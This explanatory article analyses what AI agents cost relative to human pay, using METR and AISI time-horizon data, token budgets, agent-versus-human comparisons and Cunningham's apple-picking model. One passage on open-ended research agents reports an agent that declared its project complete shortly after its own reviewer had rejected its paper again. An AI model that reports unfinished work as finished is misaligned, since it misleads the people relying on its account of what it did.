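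A third test in the reanalysis counted only successes that cost less than a set fraction of human pay, and horizons still grew almost as fast.

### Why the two answers differ

Ord's calculation divides the budget cap by the horizon, but the cap is the most that any one task may use, and most successful runs use far less. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to the whole task suite, so successes on much longer tasks also raise the horizon, and the cap has to be high enough to pay for those longer runs.

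In the reanalysis, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. But its measured horizon reached that range only when the spending cap was more than $10 per task. Dividing $10 by the horizon therefore gives an hourly cost several times higher than that of the median successful run.

This can happen even when an agent's costs never change. Suppose, for example, that each success costs an agent $1 for every hour the task takes a human. The agent attempts equal numbers of tasks lasting 15 minutes, 30 minutes, and one, two, four and eight hours. Without a spending cap, its horizon is two hours and its success rate falls at METR's average slope, so it completes 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. A cap of $2 per task is enough for tasks of up to two hours, but it turns every success on the longer tasks into a failure. Refitting METR's curve to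 the new results lowers the horizon to 1.2 hours.

| Cap per task | Longest task the cap pays for | Fitted horizon | Cap divided by horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2 hours | 1.2 hours | $1.70 per hour |
| $4 | 4 hours | 1.6 hours | $2.50 per hour |
| $8 | 8 hours | 2 hours | $4 per hour |

As the cap rises, the calculated hourly cost climbs to $4, although the true figure is $1. This happens only because the larger cap adds successes on tasks well beyond the horizon, so the increase doesn't show that the agent's hourly cost rises as it reaches longer tasks.

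GPT-5's results follow this pattern. Each time the reanalysis raised the cap, it removed the newly successful runs on tasks of each length to measure how much they had contributed to the horizon. Below $1, most of the growth came from tasks of under 16 minutes. Above $10, most came from tasks of 4 to 16 hours, which raised the horizon from about two hours toward 3.5. A company that wants two-hour tasks done doesn't need to pay for runs on these longer ones.

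The reanalysis then applied a version of Ord's method to a larger set of models, using the budget at which each model reached 95% of its uncapped horizon. This gave hourly costs of $5 to $59, which were 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of each model's successful runs on tasks near its horizon.

Ord's trend across a handful of models is hard to trust because the overstatement varies about sevenfold from model to model. The method also seems to account for only part of his most striking figures, since even the top of the new range is half the figure he gives for a human. The estimated prices probably matter a great deal, because his trend depends largely on o3 and GPT-5, the two models that METR priced as though they were o1.

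Later evidence also makes it doubtful that OpenAI's reasoning models are unusually expensive to run. Bai and colleagues ran eight models on the same scaffold and found GPT-5 among the most economical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2, an open Chinese model, used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5.

Ord's figure is how much an agent must be allowed to spend on any one task before it shows its full horizon, which is still useful to someone who runs METR's tests or sets a company's spending limits. The reanalysis instead measures how much agents spent on the tasks near their horizon that they completed. This is closer to what a user needs to know when deciding whether to give an agent a two-hour job, but the user also pays for failed attempts.

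Ord's figure is close to the cost per success if every failure uses up the whole allowance. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time, with successes costing $1.29 and failures running to a $10 cap. Each success then costs $11.29 on average, including failed runs. But many failures end sooner. Kwa and colleagues classified 32 failed runs by o1 and found that in half of them the agent had given up or submitted an answer too early.

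### How well the 3% holds up

Counting only successful runs makes agents look cheaper, by an amount that depends on the agent. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 study of coding agents, reports how many more tokens failed attempts used than successful ones on bugs that need changes in several separate places. The last column below applies those increases to a successful run that costs 3% of human pay, assuming one failure for each success.

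| Agent | Extra tokens read in failures | Extra tokens written in failures | Cost per success, as a share of human pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 44% | 38% | about 7% |
| Codex | 33% | 156% | 7 to 11% |
| Gemini CLI | 440% | 233% | 13 to 19% |

Even the worst of these is far below human pay. Bai and colleagues found the same tendency on a broader set of problems. The eight models they tested generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all eight failed than on the 230 that all eight solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues' explanation is that models can't reliably detect when a task is too hard for them, so they keep searching and rereading.

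The median is another reason for caution, because the cost per success depends on the average cost of an attempt, and a few very long runs can raise the average a lot without moving the median. If nine attempts in ten cost 3% of human pay and the tenth costs 60%, the median is 3% but the average is almost 9%. This matters most for the test that includes failures, where the reanalysis reports medians. For successful runs, it also calculated averages, which were still much lower than the hourly costs from Ord's method.

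The token prices are rough too. METR's data includes only the total tokens for each run, so the reanalysis multiplied that total by the average of the prices for tokens read and tokens written, as if agents read and wrote equal amounts. It took most of its prices from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies. Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens read by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $15 per million written, an average of $9. OpenRouter's prices for the same model were twice as high.

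Agents usually read far more than they write. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found that, in the token records of agents doing software work, 94.75% of the tokens were earlier text the model reread from a cache, and only 0.36% were text it wrote. With that mix, Anthropic's prices come to about $3 per million tokens without a discount for cached text, or about 50 cents if cached text costs a tenth of the normal price. The simple average of the input and output prices, $9, would then overstate the cost by a factor of 3 to 18.

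METR's runs may not have involved that much more reading than writing. The reanalysis's estimates were reasonably close to the exact costs METR had recorded for a few tasks. METR's scaffold also seems to have often requested several replies each time the model read the record, which would raise the share of writing.

The average price could understate the cost, but only by a fairly small amount. Even if an agent only wrote, its tokens would cost $15 per million instead of $9, and a 3% cost ratio would become 5%. The trend in cost is less certain than its level, because reasoning models write a lot while thinking. If older models mostly read and newer ones mostly wrote, averaging the prices for reading and writing could hide a rise of up to fivefold, or more if caching made reading cheaper. That case is extreme, but a modest rise could go unnoticed.

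Differences in scaffolds also add noise. For example, METR gave o1 and o1-preview a different scaffold from most other models because these two struggled to use tools. The reanalysis found no data that held the scaffold fixed, but argued that scaffold differences would noticeably affect the trend only if they changed costs many times over. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, which used the same scaffold for every model, newer models weren't consistently more expensive. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 combined high accuracy with low cost, while Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 cost more. But experts estimated that only three of the 500 tasks would take more than four hours, so the experiment provides little evidence about costs at the long horizons of recent models.

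The human cost in the ratio is also uncertain, especially for the strongest models. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the reanalysis's selection rule covers tasks of about 9.5 to 15.5 hours. METR has few tasks that long, and most of their lengths are estimated rather than measured. One of the original paper's main authors wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that systematic errors in those estimates could distort the measured acceleration in progress. They would also distort cost ratios. If METR estimates that a task takes 12 hours and it really takes six, the true cost ratio is twice the calculated one.

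The saving also depends on which human the agent replaces. On METR's internal issues, maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors. If that held here and both earned the same hourly pay, an agent that costs 3% as much as a contractor would cost 15 to 54% as much as a maintainer. The agent would still be cheaper, but a few failures or some checking could remove the advantage.

Some of the problems make agents look more expensive than they need to be. METR's agents had no incentive to keep costs down, so a user who cared about cost could probably get some of the same results for less. Ord's comparison also covers only models that were at the frontier when they came out. Epoch AI, a research institute, objects that the comparison therefore misses how quickly the price of a given ability falls afterward.

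The evidence that the cost ratio is low is stronger than the evidence that it has stayed exactly constant. Correcting for failures might raise the 3% ratio several-fold, and correcting for cached text might lower it by a similar factor. Neither correction would bring an agent's cost near a contractor's, but it is harder to rule out a gradual rise or fall in the ratio over the past two years.

### Newer evidence on cost

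Ord, who commented on a draft of the reanalysis, had hoped that METR would follow up his analysis using its own data. In its later work on costs, METR has mostly studied instead how results improve as humans and agents spend more.

In *Expenditure on Agents* (2026), Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, argues that agents can broadly either do a task more cheaply than humans or can't do it at all. He argues that there are few tasks an agent can do only at a higher cost than a human. Ord's figure of $350 an hour for o3 would put tasks at o3's full horizon in that small group. The cost ratios in the reanalysis fit Cunningham's description better.

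The two accounts agree that agents' returns diminish steeply. Cunningham uses this to explain why companies might spend little on agents that are very valuable to them. A company should keep spending on agents until another dollar brings in only a dollar of value. At that point, the ratio of its spending to the value of the work equals the elasticity, which is the percentage increase in value from spending 1% more. If spending 1% more would add 0.1% more value, the company is spending a tenth of what the work is worth. Low spending on agents may therefore mean that spending more would add little value, even though the first dollars added a lot.

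The pattern is less clear for open-ended problems, where more money could always go toward a better result. In July 2026, METR tested six models on speeding up the training of a small language model. According to the news site The Decoder, METR found that humans were the better use of money above a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model.

Frontier models also differ so much in cost that a trend depends on which models are included. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on long AI research tasks in June and July 2026 and estimated their costs from public prices. It scored each model's performance by its best result from three attempts.

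| Model | Best-of-three score | Mean inference cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.790 | $89.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.772 | $16.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.757 | $33.00 |

At METR's 2025 rate of $143.61 an hour, the cost of Opus 4.7 would pay for about 38 minutes of an engineer's time, and the cost of GPT-5.5 for about seven. Two cheaper models, LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored somewhat lower and cost around $4 per task. Plotting only the top scorer, Opus 4.7, would show a cost more than five times as high as plotting GPT-5.5, though their scores differ by only about 2%.

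## How the horizon changes with the budget

Researchers measure the effect of budget by giving one model the same tasks with different budgets. Records of past runs include only what agents happened to spend, so they don't show what the same agents would have done with ten times the money or a tenth of it.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this with budgets far above the usual ones. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They ran three versions of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five sets of tasks. They also reused AISI's results on two sets of cybersecurity tasks, which brought the total to 12 models and the largest budget to 100 million tokens.

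All six models used the same simple scaffold and made five attempts at each task in each of two conditions. When a run's record passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary so it could keep working. It could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition, the software reported whether each answer was right and ended the run at the first correct one. In the other, it confirmed only that it had saved the answer, and the run continued until the model used up its tokens or kept repeating itself. In both conditions, a run succeeded if any answer was correct. For HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the run's score was that of its best answer.

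### What a larger budget buys

The table gives the average gain from raising the usual published budget to the experiment's cap. The last column converts each gain to a common scale, points gained per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Tasks | Usual budget | Cap in the experiment | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
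| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks have little left to gain beyond their usual budgets. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, but the gain on TerminalBench is small mainly because the budget rose only 37%, from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens. In their own test for a plateau, which measured how fast each curve was still rising over the last doubling of the budget before the cap, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench.

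The gains also depend on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post about the same line of work, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. So 1 million tokens is far too few for an agent doing this kind of work, while on SWE-Bench Pro, going beyond 16 million adds little. The FrontierMath figure is the least reliable in the table, because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied among models by about as much as the average gain.

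Agents used some of the extra tokens to make more guesses. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting additional answers added 25 points when the model was told whether each one was right, and 9 points when it wasn't. Users with automatic tests can give an agent this feedback cheaply, but most users would have to pay someone to check each answer. When McFadyen and colleagues rescored the runs without feedback by counting only the first or last answer, which is closer to what a user would receive, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

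The curves also make the agent look cheaper than it would be for a user, who would pay for the whole run. They record a success at the point where the model first submits a correct answer, even if it has not confirmed that the answer is correct and goes on working.

### Where newer models gain

A newer model can do better than an older one by solving new tasks, solving the same tasks more often, or solving them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured each separately on six benchmarks. A model's reach is the share of tasks it solves in at least two runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many tokens it uses to solve them.

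Reach improved on all six benchmarks, with the largest gains on FrontierMath and AISI's cyber tasks. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

Newer models solve harder tasks, which probably take more tokens, and this could hide a real improvement in efficiency. To check, the researchers repeated the comparison using only tasks that every model could solve, and the results were similar. According to AISI, newer models still do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task suite.

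So a new model is useful mostly because it can finish jobs that the old one couldn't, and only sometimes because it does the old jobs with fewer tokens. Even then, the bill may not be lower, because the efficiency measure counts only the tokens the model writes and leaves out the cost of rereading and any difference in price between models.

A small budget also understates a new model's ability more than an old one's. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving at larger budgets. The best model can also depend on the budget. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long office-style computer tasks, GPT-5.5 is the better choice with few tokens, and Claude Opus is better when cost doesn't matter. Completing these tasks takes far more tokens than making partial progress on them.

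### Long tasks reach the cap first

A token cap affects long tasks most because they need the most tokens. AISI looked for the cheapest successful run by any model on each of 211 METR tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. The tokens needed followed a power law in human time:

tokens = *k* · *t*^*b*

Here *t* is the human time, *k* is a constant, and the exponent *b* was between about 0.7 and 1. An eight-hour task needs eight times as many tokens as a one-hour task if *b* is 1, and about 4.3 times as many if *b* is 0.7. The tokens needed per hour of human work stay level or fall as tasks get longer, which fits the earlier finding that cost ratios were lower on longer tasks.

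However, AISI also gives round figures that don't fit this exponent. It says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. A working week is 40 hours, so a thousandfold increase in tokens would mean 25 times as many tokens per hour of human work. If token prices stayed the same, an agent that cost 3% of human pay on one-hour tasks would cost 75% on one-week tasks.

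Individual cases vary too much to show which is right. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per human hour. On MirrorCode, a test from Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. If that means 100 hours, it used up to 10 million tokens per human hour, although it may not have needed them all. But Claude Mythos Preview solved cyber tasks that would take a human eight hours or more with at most about 300,000 tokens per human hour. The exponent is also an average with a lot of variation, and AISI expects it may change as models improve.

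Time limits can stop agents early, as token limits do. *AIChipBench* (2026) tests whether agents can design chips for running AI models, with caps on time, tool calls and tokens written. Evaluators accepted 252 of 288 attempts when the chip had to work for one step, and 115 of 288 when it had to work for 16. Raising all three caps by half increased the 16-step figure to 169. In another set of 1,888 attempts, 489 reached a cap without submitting anything, and about two-thirds of those ran out of time.

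Many of these agents were close to finishing. In one group of tasks with detailed feedback, 43 failed attempts ended at a cap. In 39 of them, either the design never had the kind of fault being tested for or the agent had already fixed it.

### AISI's capped horizons

AISI calculates time horizons for cybersecurity much as METR does for software, but reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. As of February 2026, frontier models' horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later had horizons well above that trend.

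AISI knew that the cap understated what models could do. It kept the cap because, without it, models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The longest task in the suite takes a human 12 hours. If a model solves nearly everything, its fitted success rate never falls to 80% within the range of the tasks, and the horizon could be 13 hours or 300. The cap makes models fail some tasks, which lets AISI estimate the horizon.

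By spring 2026 the cap no longer did this well. Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time within the cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under the cap, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it.

AISI later estimated horizons at larger budgets:

| Model | Budget | Horizon | Horizon gained per doubling of the budget |
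|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier (80% success) | 2.5M to 50M | about 2 h to 14 h | 57% |
| One recent frontier model (80% success) | 2.5M to 50M | about 40 min to 4 h | 51% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (50% success) | 2M to 10M | 3.1 h to 10.5 h | 69% |

The last row is from a separate study by Lyptus Research, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The 14-hour figure is somewhat doubtful because no task in AISI's suite is that long.

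For models released over the past year, the frontier also rises about 60% more steeply with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A 60% steeper trend would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. Comparing AISI's doubling times with METR's therefore requires knowing the budgets behind both.

Even the larger token budget would cost little compared with human pay. At Anthropic's prices for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an agent that mostly rereads its own record would cost between 50 cents and $3 per million tokens, depending on the discount for cached text. Fifty million tokens would cost $25 to $150. At METR's rate of $143.61 an hour, 14 hours of expert time costs about $2,000, so using the full budget would cost between 1 and 7% of human pay. With the smaller budget, the range is 0.4 to 3%. These percentages are upper limits, since most successful runs end well before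 the cap, and they suggest that AISI's longer horizons would be affordable.

### Why METR's curves are flatter

In METR's tests on software tasks, large budgets helped much less. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and gained little beyond 5 million tokens. METR concluded that none of the models on its chart was likely to gain much from a larger budget.

METR first ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with 8 million tokens. The curve of horizon against tokens used hadn't clearly levelled off, so METR ran the test again with 32 million. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that the preliminary horizon barely changed. This is stronger evidence than a curve from a single budget, because METR ran the agent at both budgets.

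The scaffold doesn't seem to explain the flat curves. In the same study, Opus 4.5 did about as well with METR's simple scaffold as with Claude Code, which Anthropic has tuned for its own models. GPT-5 did no better with Codex than with METR's scaffold.

The age of the models explains some of the difference from AISI's results. AISI says that, until recently, many models levelled off quickly on cyber tasks too, because they lost track of what they had done and recovered badly from mistakes. But the tasks and the rules probably matter at least as much. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models tested on AISI's cyber tasks, including o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, were still improving at 50 million tokens. In most of these tasks, the agent searches for a hidden string of text that proves it has broken into a system, and AISI's software reports whether it has succeeded, so it can keep trying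 until it does. METR's agents usually have to decide when the work is good enough to hand in, and more tokens don't help an agent that wrongly believes it has finished.

### Three shapes of curve

Whether a single horizon is a fair summary depends on the shape of the curve of results against budget. METR's review of ways to measure agents discusses three shapes. The curve may level off, so that beyond some point more spending no longer improves the result. It may be log-linear, with each tenfold increase in the budget adding the same amount to the result. Or it may follow a power law, with each tenfold increase multiplying the result by the same factor.

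Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours with a million tokens and four hours with ten million. All three shapes fit these two measurements:

| Budget | Levels off | Log-linear | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 h | 2 h | 2 h |
| 10 million | 4 h | 4 h | 4 h |
| 100 million | 4 h | 6 h | 8 h |
| 1 billion | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h |

If the curve levels off, the headline horizon is four hours for anyone with a large enough budget, and it hardly matters how far past ten million the evaluator went. METR's large budgets are appropriate for such a curve.

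If the curve is log-linear or a power law, there is no single horizon to report. In this example, the horizon is four hours only at a budget of ten million tokens. For a power law, METR suggests reporting the elasticity, which is the percentage increase in the horizon when the token budget grows by 1%. The elasticity is about 0.3 here and between 0.6 and 0.76 for the cyber horizons above.

A larger budget can lengthen the horizon without being worthwhile. On the power-law curve, the budget per hour of horizon grows from half a million tokens to more than 60 million. Human pay grows in proportion to the length of the task, so an agent's budget grows no faster than human pay only if the elasticity is at least 1. With a lower elasticity, the budget per hour always rises, but an agent that starts at a few percent of human pay can increase its hourly budget many times over before it reaches the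 human's wage.

Telling the shapes apart requires data from a wide range of budgets. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so they can't follow a log-linear curve or a power law forever. The success rate on a nearly solved benchmark will therefore seem to level off even if the agent could benefit from more tokens on harder tasks.

### One long run or several short ones

A user with ten million tokens can give them all to one run, or start ten separate runs with a million each and keep any that succeeds. If a run with budget *x* succeeds with probability *p*(*x*), and the runs are independent, then splitting a budget *B* into *k* runs succeeds with probability

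1 − (1 − *p*(*B*/*k*))^*k*

Splitting the budget into several short runs helps when each run has a fair chance of success, but not when the runs are too short to finish the task. In practice, splitting helps less than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that runs are independent, while in fact the same tasks keep failing.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with ten at the same total budget. Ten short runs raised the success rate from 42 to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50 to 78% on HealthBench, where each question stands alone. The gain was three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and six on TerminalBench. On these three, splitting the budget started to help only when the total was close to the cap. A coding agent needs many steps to understand the project, and each new run has to repeat them.

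On all five benchmarks, newer models benefited less from splitting the budget across several runs. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. This fits the general finding that newer models make better use of a large budget within a single run.

*Infrathon* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents speed up the software that runs AI models. It compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs, keeping total machine time the same rather than total tokens. The long run did better in nine of the 12 comparisons, including all six for OpenAI's Astra. Claude did better with shorter runs on three of the six tasks. The better way to divide a budget can therefore differ even between two of the strongest current models.

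The comparisons count a set of runs as successful if any one of them succeeds. Someone has to find the successful run, and checking ten attempts takes more work than checking one. METR took this calculation to an extreme by imagining an agent that did as well on each task as the best agent it had tested on that task. This agent would have a horizon of about ten hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR doubts that anyone could build an agent close to this with only one attempt per task, because the calculation picks the luckiest agent for each task after seeing the results.

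### The affordable horizon

A flat token cap allows spending that is a much larger share of human pay on short tasks than on long ones. At the prices above, 2.5 million tokens cost $1.25 to $7.50, which an expert earns in half a minute to three minutes. Using the full cap therefore costs at least half of the expert's pay for a one-minute task, but less than half a percent for a 12-hour task.

The 2026 reanalysis of METR's runs on LessWrong used a cap that grows with the task instead. It asked how long a task can be if the agent has to complete it and also spend no more than a set fraction of what a human would earn. At each task length *t*, it multiplied two probabilities:

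*P*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) × *a*(*t*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance that the agent succeeds, and *a*(*t*) is the chance that a successful run costs less than the cap. The affordable horizon is the longest task for which *P*(*t*) is at least one half. The reanalysis fitted a separate logistic curve to each factor because agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but their successful runs are more likely to cost less than the cap.

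The next table shows how the two factors combine for an agent with an ordinary horizon of two hours and METR's average slope, assuming for simplicity that *a* is the same at every length.

| Successful runs under the cap | Success rate the agent needs | Affordable horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2 h |
| 95% | 53% | 1 h 46 min |
| 80% | 63% | 1 h 7 min |
| 60% | 83% | 19 min |
| under 50% | more than 100% | none |

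The reanalysis used spending caps ranging from a quarter of human pay down to 1/32. Tighter caps shortened Claude Opus 4's horizon only modestly. Across models released since 2024, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both without a cap and with caps as low as 1/32 of human pay. At those rates, horizons grow 12- to 16-fold in a year. With a success threshold of 80% instead of 50%, the doubling times were 2.8 to 3.1 months.

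This is good evidence that the rise in METR's horizons didn't depend on ever higher spending. But the reanalysis acknowledges that strict caps remove some models. The strictest cap, 1/32 or 3.1%, is almost exactly the median cost of a successful run near the leading models' horizons. A model with that median would exceed the cap in about half of its successes near its horizon, and it might have no affordable horizon at all. The 1/32 trend therefore covers only unusually cheap models, and it has fewer points than the other trends.

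Equal doubling times also don't show how far the affordable horizon lies below the ordinary one. If the affordable horizon were a quarter as long and both doubled every three months, it would trail by two doublings, or six months. That delay would be short for a forecast of several years, but it could matter a lot to a company deciding what to automate now.

The method also applies the cap to each attempt, so the user's cost per success can exceed the cap once failed attempts are counted. It leaves out the cost of checking the work. Agents rarely succeed on the longest tasks, so the affordability curve there is based on few runs. The success curve is uncertain too. METR found that, for recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A tight cap moves the affordable horizon toward the part of the curve where success rates are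 60 to 80%, so a different curve could lengthen it while shortening the ordinary horizon.

### Telling the agent its budget

The reanalysis applied its spending caps after the runs had finished, so the agents weren't told about them. This can make an agent look worse than it is. Suppose an agent has a correct solution to a two-hour task after spending $4, then spends another $8 checking it. A cap of 1/32 of human pay is about $9, so the $12 run counts as a failure. An agent told it had $9 might have submitted its work after spending $4.

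The error can also be an overestimate of what an agent can do on a small budget. An agent with a $500 budget might read the code carefully first and still finish for $8. With a $9 budget, the same agent might skip the reading and make a mistake. Counting the $8 run as a success under the $9 limit assumes the agent would have worked the same way with less to spend.

AISI's horizons and METR's curves of horizon against tokens have the same weakness, because both come from cutting off longer runs at different points. *AIChipBench* avoids this by running new attempts under each set of caps. METR's test of Opus 4.5 also used new attempts, with messages telling the agent how many tokens it had left. But the test's two budgets, 8 million and 32 million tokens, both seem to be on the flat part of that model's curve, so the test gives little evidence of how the model would behave with a budget tight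 enough to affect its horizon.

Current agents may not make much use of information about their remaining budget. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents worked on research projects that lasted for days and could check their remaining tokens, computing power and time at any point. Both finished with more than half of their token budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected its paper again. The other tried six approaches in its first 14 hours, none of which worked, and did not change course in the remaining 110 hours. The paper suggests that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text about how long tasks take people.

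These agents spent too little, whereas a cap is meant to prevent overspending. But an agent that can't tell what its budget is worth may also be slow to economize when the budget is small. Researchers could test this directly by rerunning current models with each task's budget set at a fixed share of human pay, and telling the models the budget before they start.

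## Agents and humans given the same money or time

To compare agents with humans, researchers give both the same open-ended problem, where better solutions score higher, and check which has the higher score after the same number of hours or dollars. A curve of an agent's results against its budget shows whether more spending helps the agent, but not whether spending the same money on a person would achieve more.

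### RE-Bench

METR ran a comparison of this kind in 2024 on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems that later joined its time-horizon suite. Each problem starts from a working but mediocre solution, such as a slow script for fine-tuning a language model. Scores are scaled so that the starting solution gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. Of 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts, 82% improved on the starting solution and 24% matched or beat the reference.

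With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the humans. With eight hours, the humans scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. For the 32-hour scores, METR took the best of several separate attempts totaling 32 hours, which for humans meant four eight-hour attempts. One person with 32 hours could have built on their earlier work, so the comparison may understate what humans gain from more time.

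Comparing agents and humans at equal time also favors the humans. An eight-hour agent run used about $123 of tokens, while METR paid its experts about $1,855 on average. Neither figure includes the cost of the chips both used for experiments. For the price of one human attempt, a user could have bought 15 agent runs and kept the best, so the humans would have overtaken the agents later at equal spending than they did at equal time.

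The agents in that contest ran on 2024 models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* gives newer models' success rates on the seven problems, based on METR's run logs and human-performance threshold.

| Model | Share of runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

Opus 4.6 therefore almost always meets the threshold. The success rate doesn't show how far above the threshold it scored, or whether four experts with a day each would still beat it.

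### Where the two curves cross

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that keeps the full scores and counts all the money. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which a human's improvement on a problem catches up with an agent's. If *s*_A(*x*) is the agent's score after spending *x* dollars and *s*_H(*x*) is the human's, the expenditure horizon is the largest *x* for which

*s*_A(*x*) ≥ *s*_H(*x*)

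Below that budget, the agent is the better buy for someone who can use only an agent or a human, not both. The budget should cover everything the work needs, including the agent's tokens and the chips for its experiments.

Suppose people can speed up a program by 1% for every $2,500 of their pay, and an agent's percentage gain follows the curve 1.2 × (1 − *e*^(−*x*/500)). These are the results for each side working alone:

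| Spending | Agent's gain | Human's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.76% | 0.20% |
| $900 | 1.00% | 0.36% |
| $2,000 | 1.18% | 0.80% |
| $3,000 | 1.20% | 1.20% |
| $5,000 | 1.20% | 2.00% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is about $3,000, but a buyer who can also hire people should switch from the agent to people at about $900, when another dollar buys the same improvement from either. By then the agent has produced a 1% gain that would have cost $2,500 in human pay, a saving of $1,600. Spending another $2,100 on the agent, to reach $3,000, would add 0.2%, which a person would deliver for $500.

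METR calls this second figure the cost saving. It is the largest gap between what a human would have charged for the agent's result and what the agent spent:

max over *x* of ( *s*_H⁻¹(*s*_A(*x*)) − *x* )

Here *s*_H⁻¹ gives the human spending needed to reach a given score. The cost saving is closer to what an agent is worth to its user, but METR prefers to report the expenditure horizon because it is easier to explain and estimate. The two are nearly equal when an agent makes all its progress almost at once and then stops. For example, an agent that found the whole 1.2% for $50 would save $2,950.

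### The apple-picking model

An agent that beats a person at a budget of $900 may still lose at $1,800 or more, even if the extra money is spent on running it again. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why by comparing improving an algorithm to picking apples from a tree. The agent is a robot that picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the low branches, while the human is slower but can reach every apple. Once the low branches are bare, a second robot of the same height has little to pick.

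If λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, the share left on the tree is

λ · *e*^(−*r*_H *x*_H − *r*_A *x*_A) + (1 − λ) · *e*^(−*r*_H *x*_H)

Here *x*_H and *x*_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and *r*_H and *r*_A are the rates at which each finds apples per dollar. The first term covers the low apples, which both humans and agents can find, and the second covers the high apples, which only humans can find.

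The agent is worth using at all if λ*r*_A is greater than *r*_H. It should then run until its spending reaches

(1/*r*_A) · ln( λ(*r*_A − *r*_H) / ((1 − λ) *r*_H) )

after which all further money should go to people. The agent in the example above is an apple-picker that can reach 1.2% of the tree. With *r*_A at 1/500 and *r*_H at 1/250,000, the formula again gives about $900. A second $900 spent on the same agent would add only 0.17%, less than half of what a person would add for that money.

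In the model, earlier human work doesn't change how an agent compares with a person, because humans make the same proportion of the easy improvements as of the hard ones. Earlier agent work does change the comparison, because agents make only the easy improvements. An agent can therefore compare well with a person on code that only people have worked on, and poorly on the same code after another agent has worked on it. A new agent that can handle harder improvements makes the ones now within its ability, then stalls too. People keep improving the code by the same percentage per dollar, starting from the better code that the agents left.

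What agents have found so far gives some support for this. Cunningham and Shetty describe an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who let an agent work for about two days on his code for training a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that together cut training time by 11%. Karpathy had missed these changes when tuning by hand, but he didn't consider them ground-breaking research. They included adjustments to the optimizer's settings and even a different random seed.

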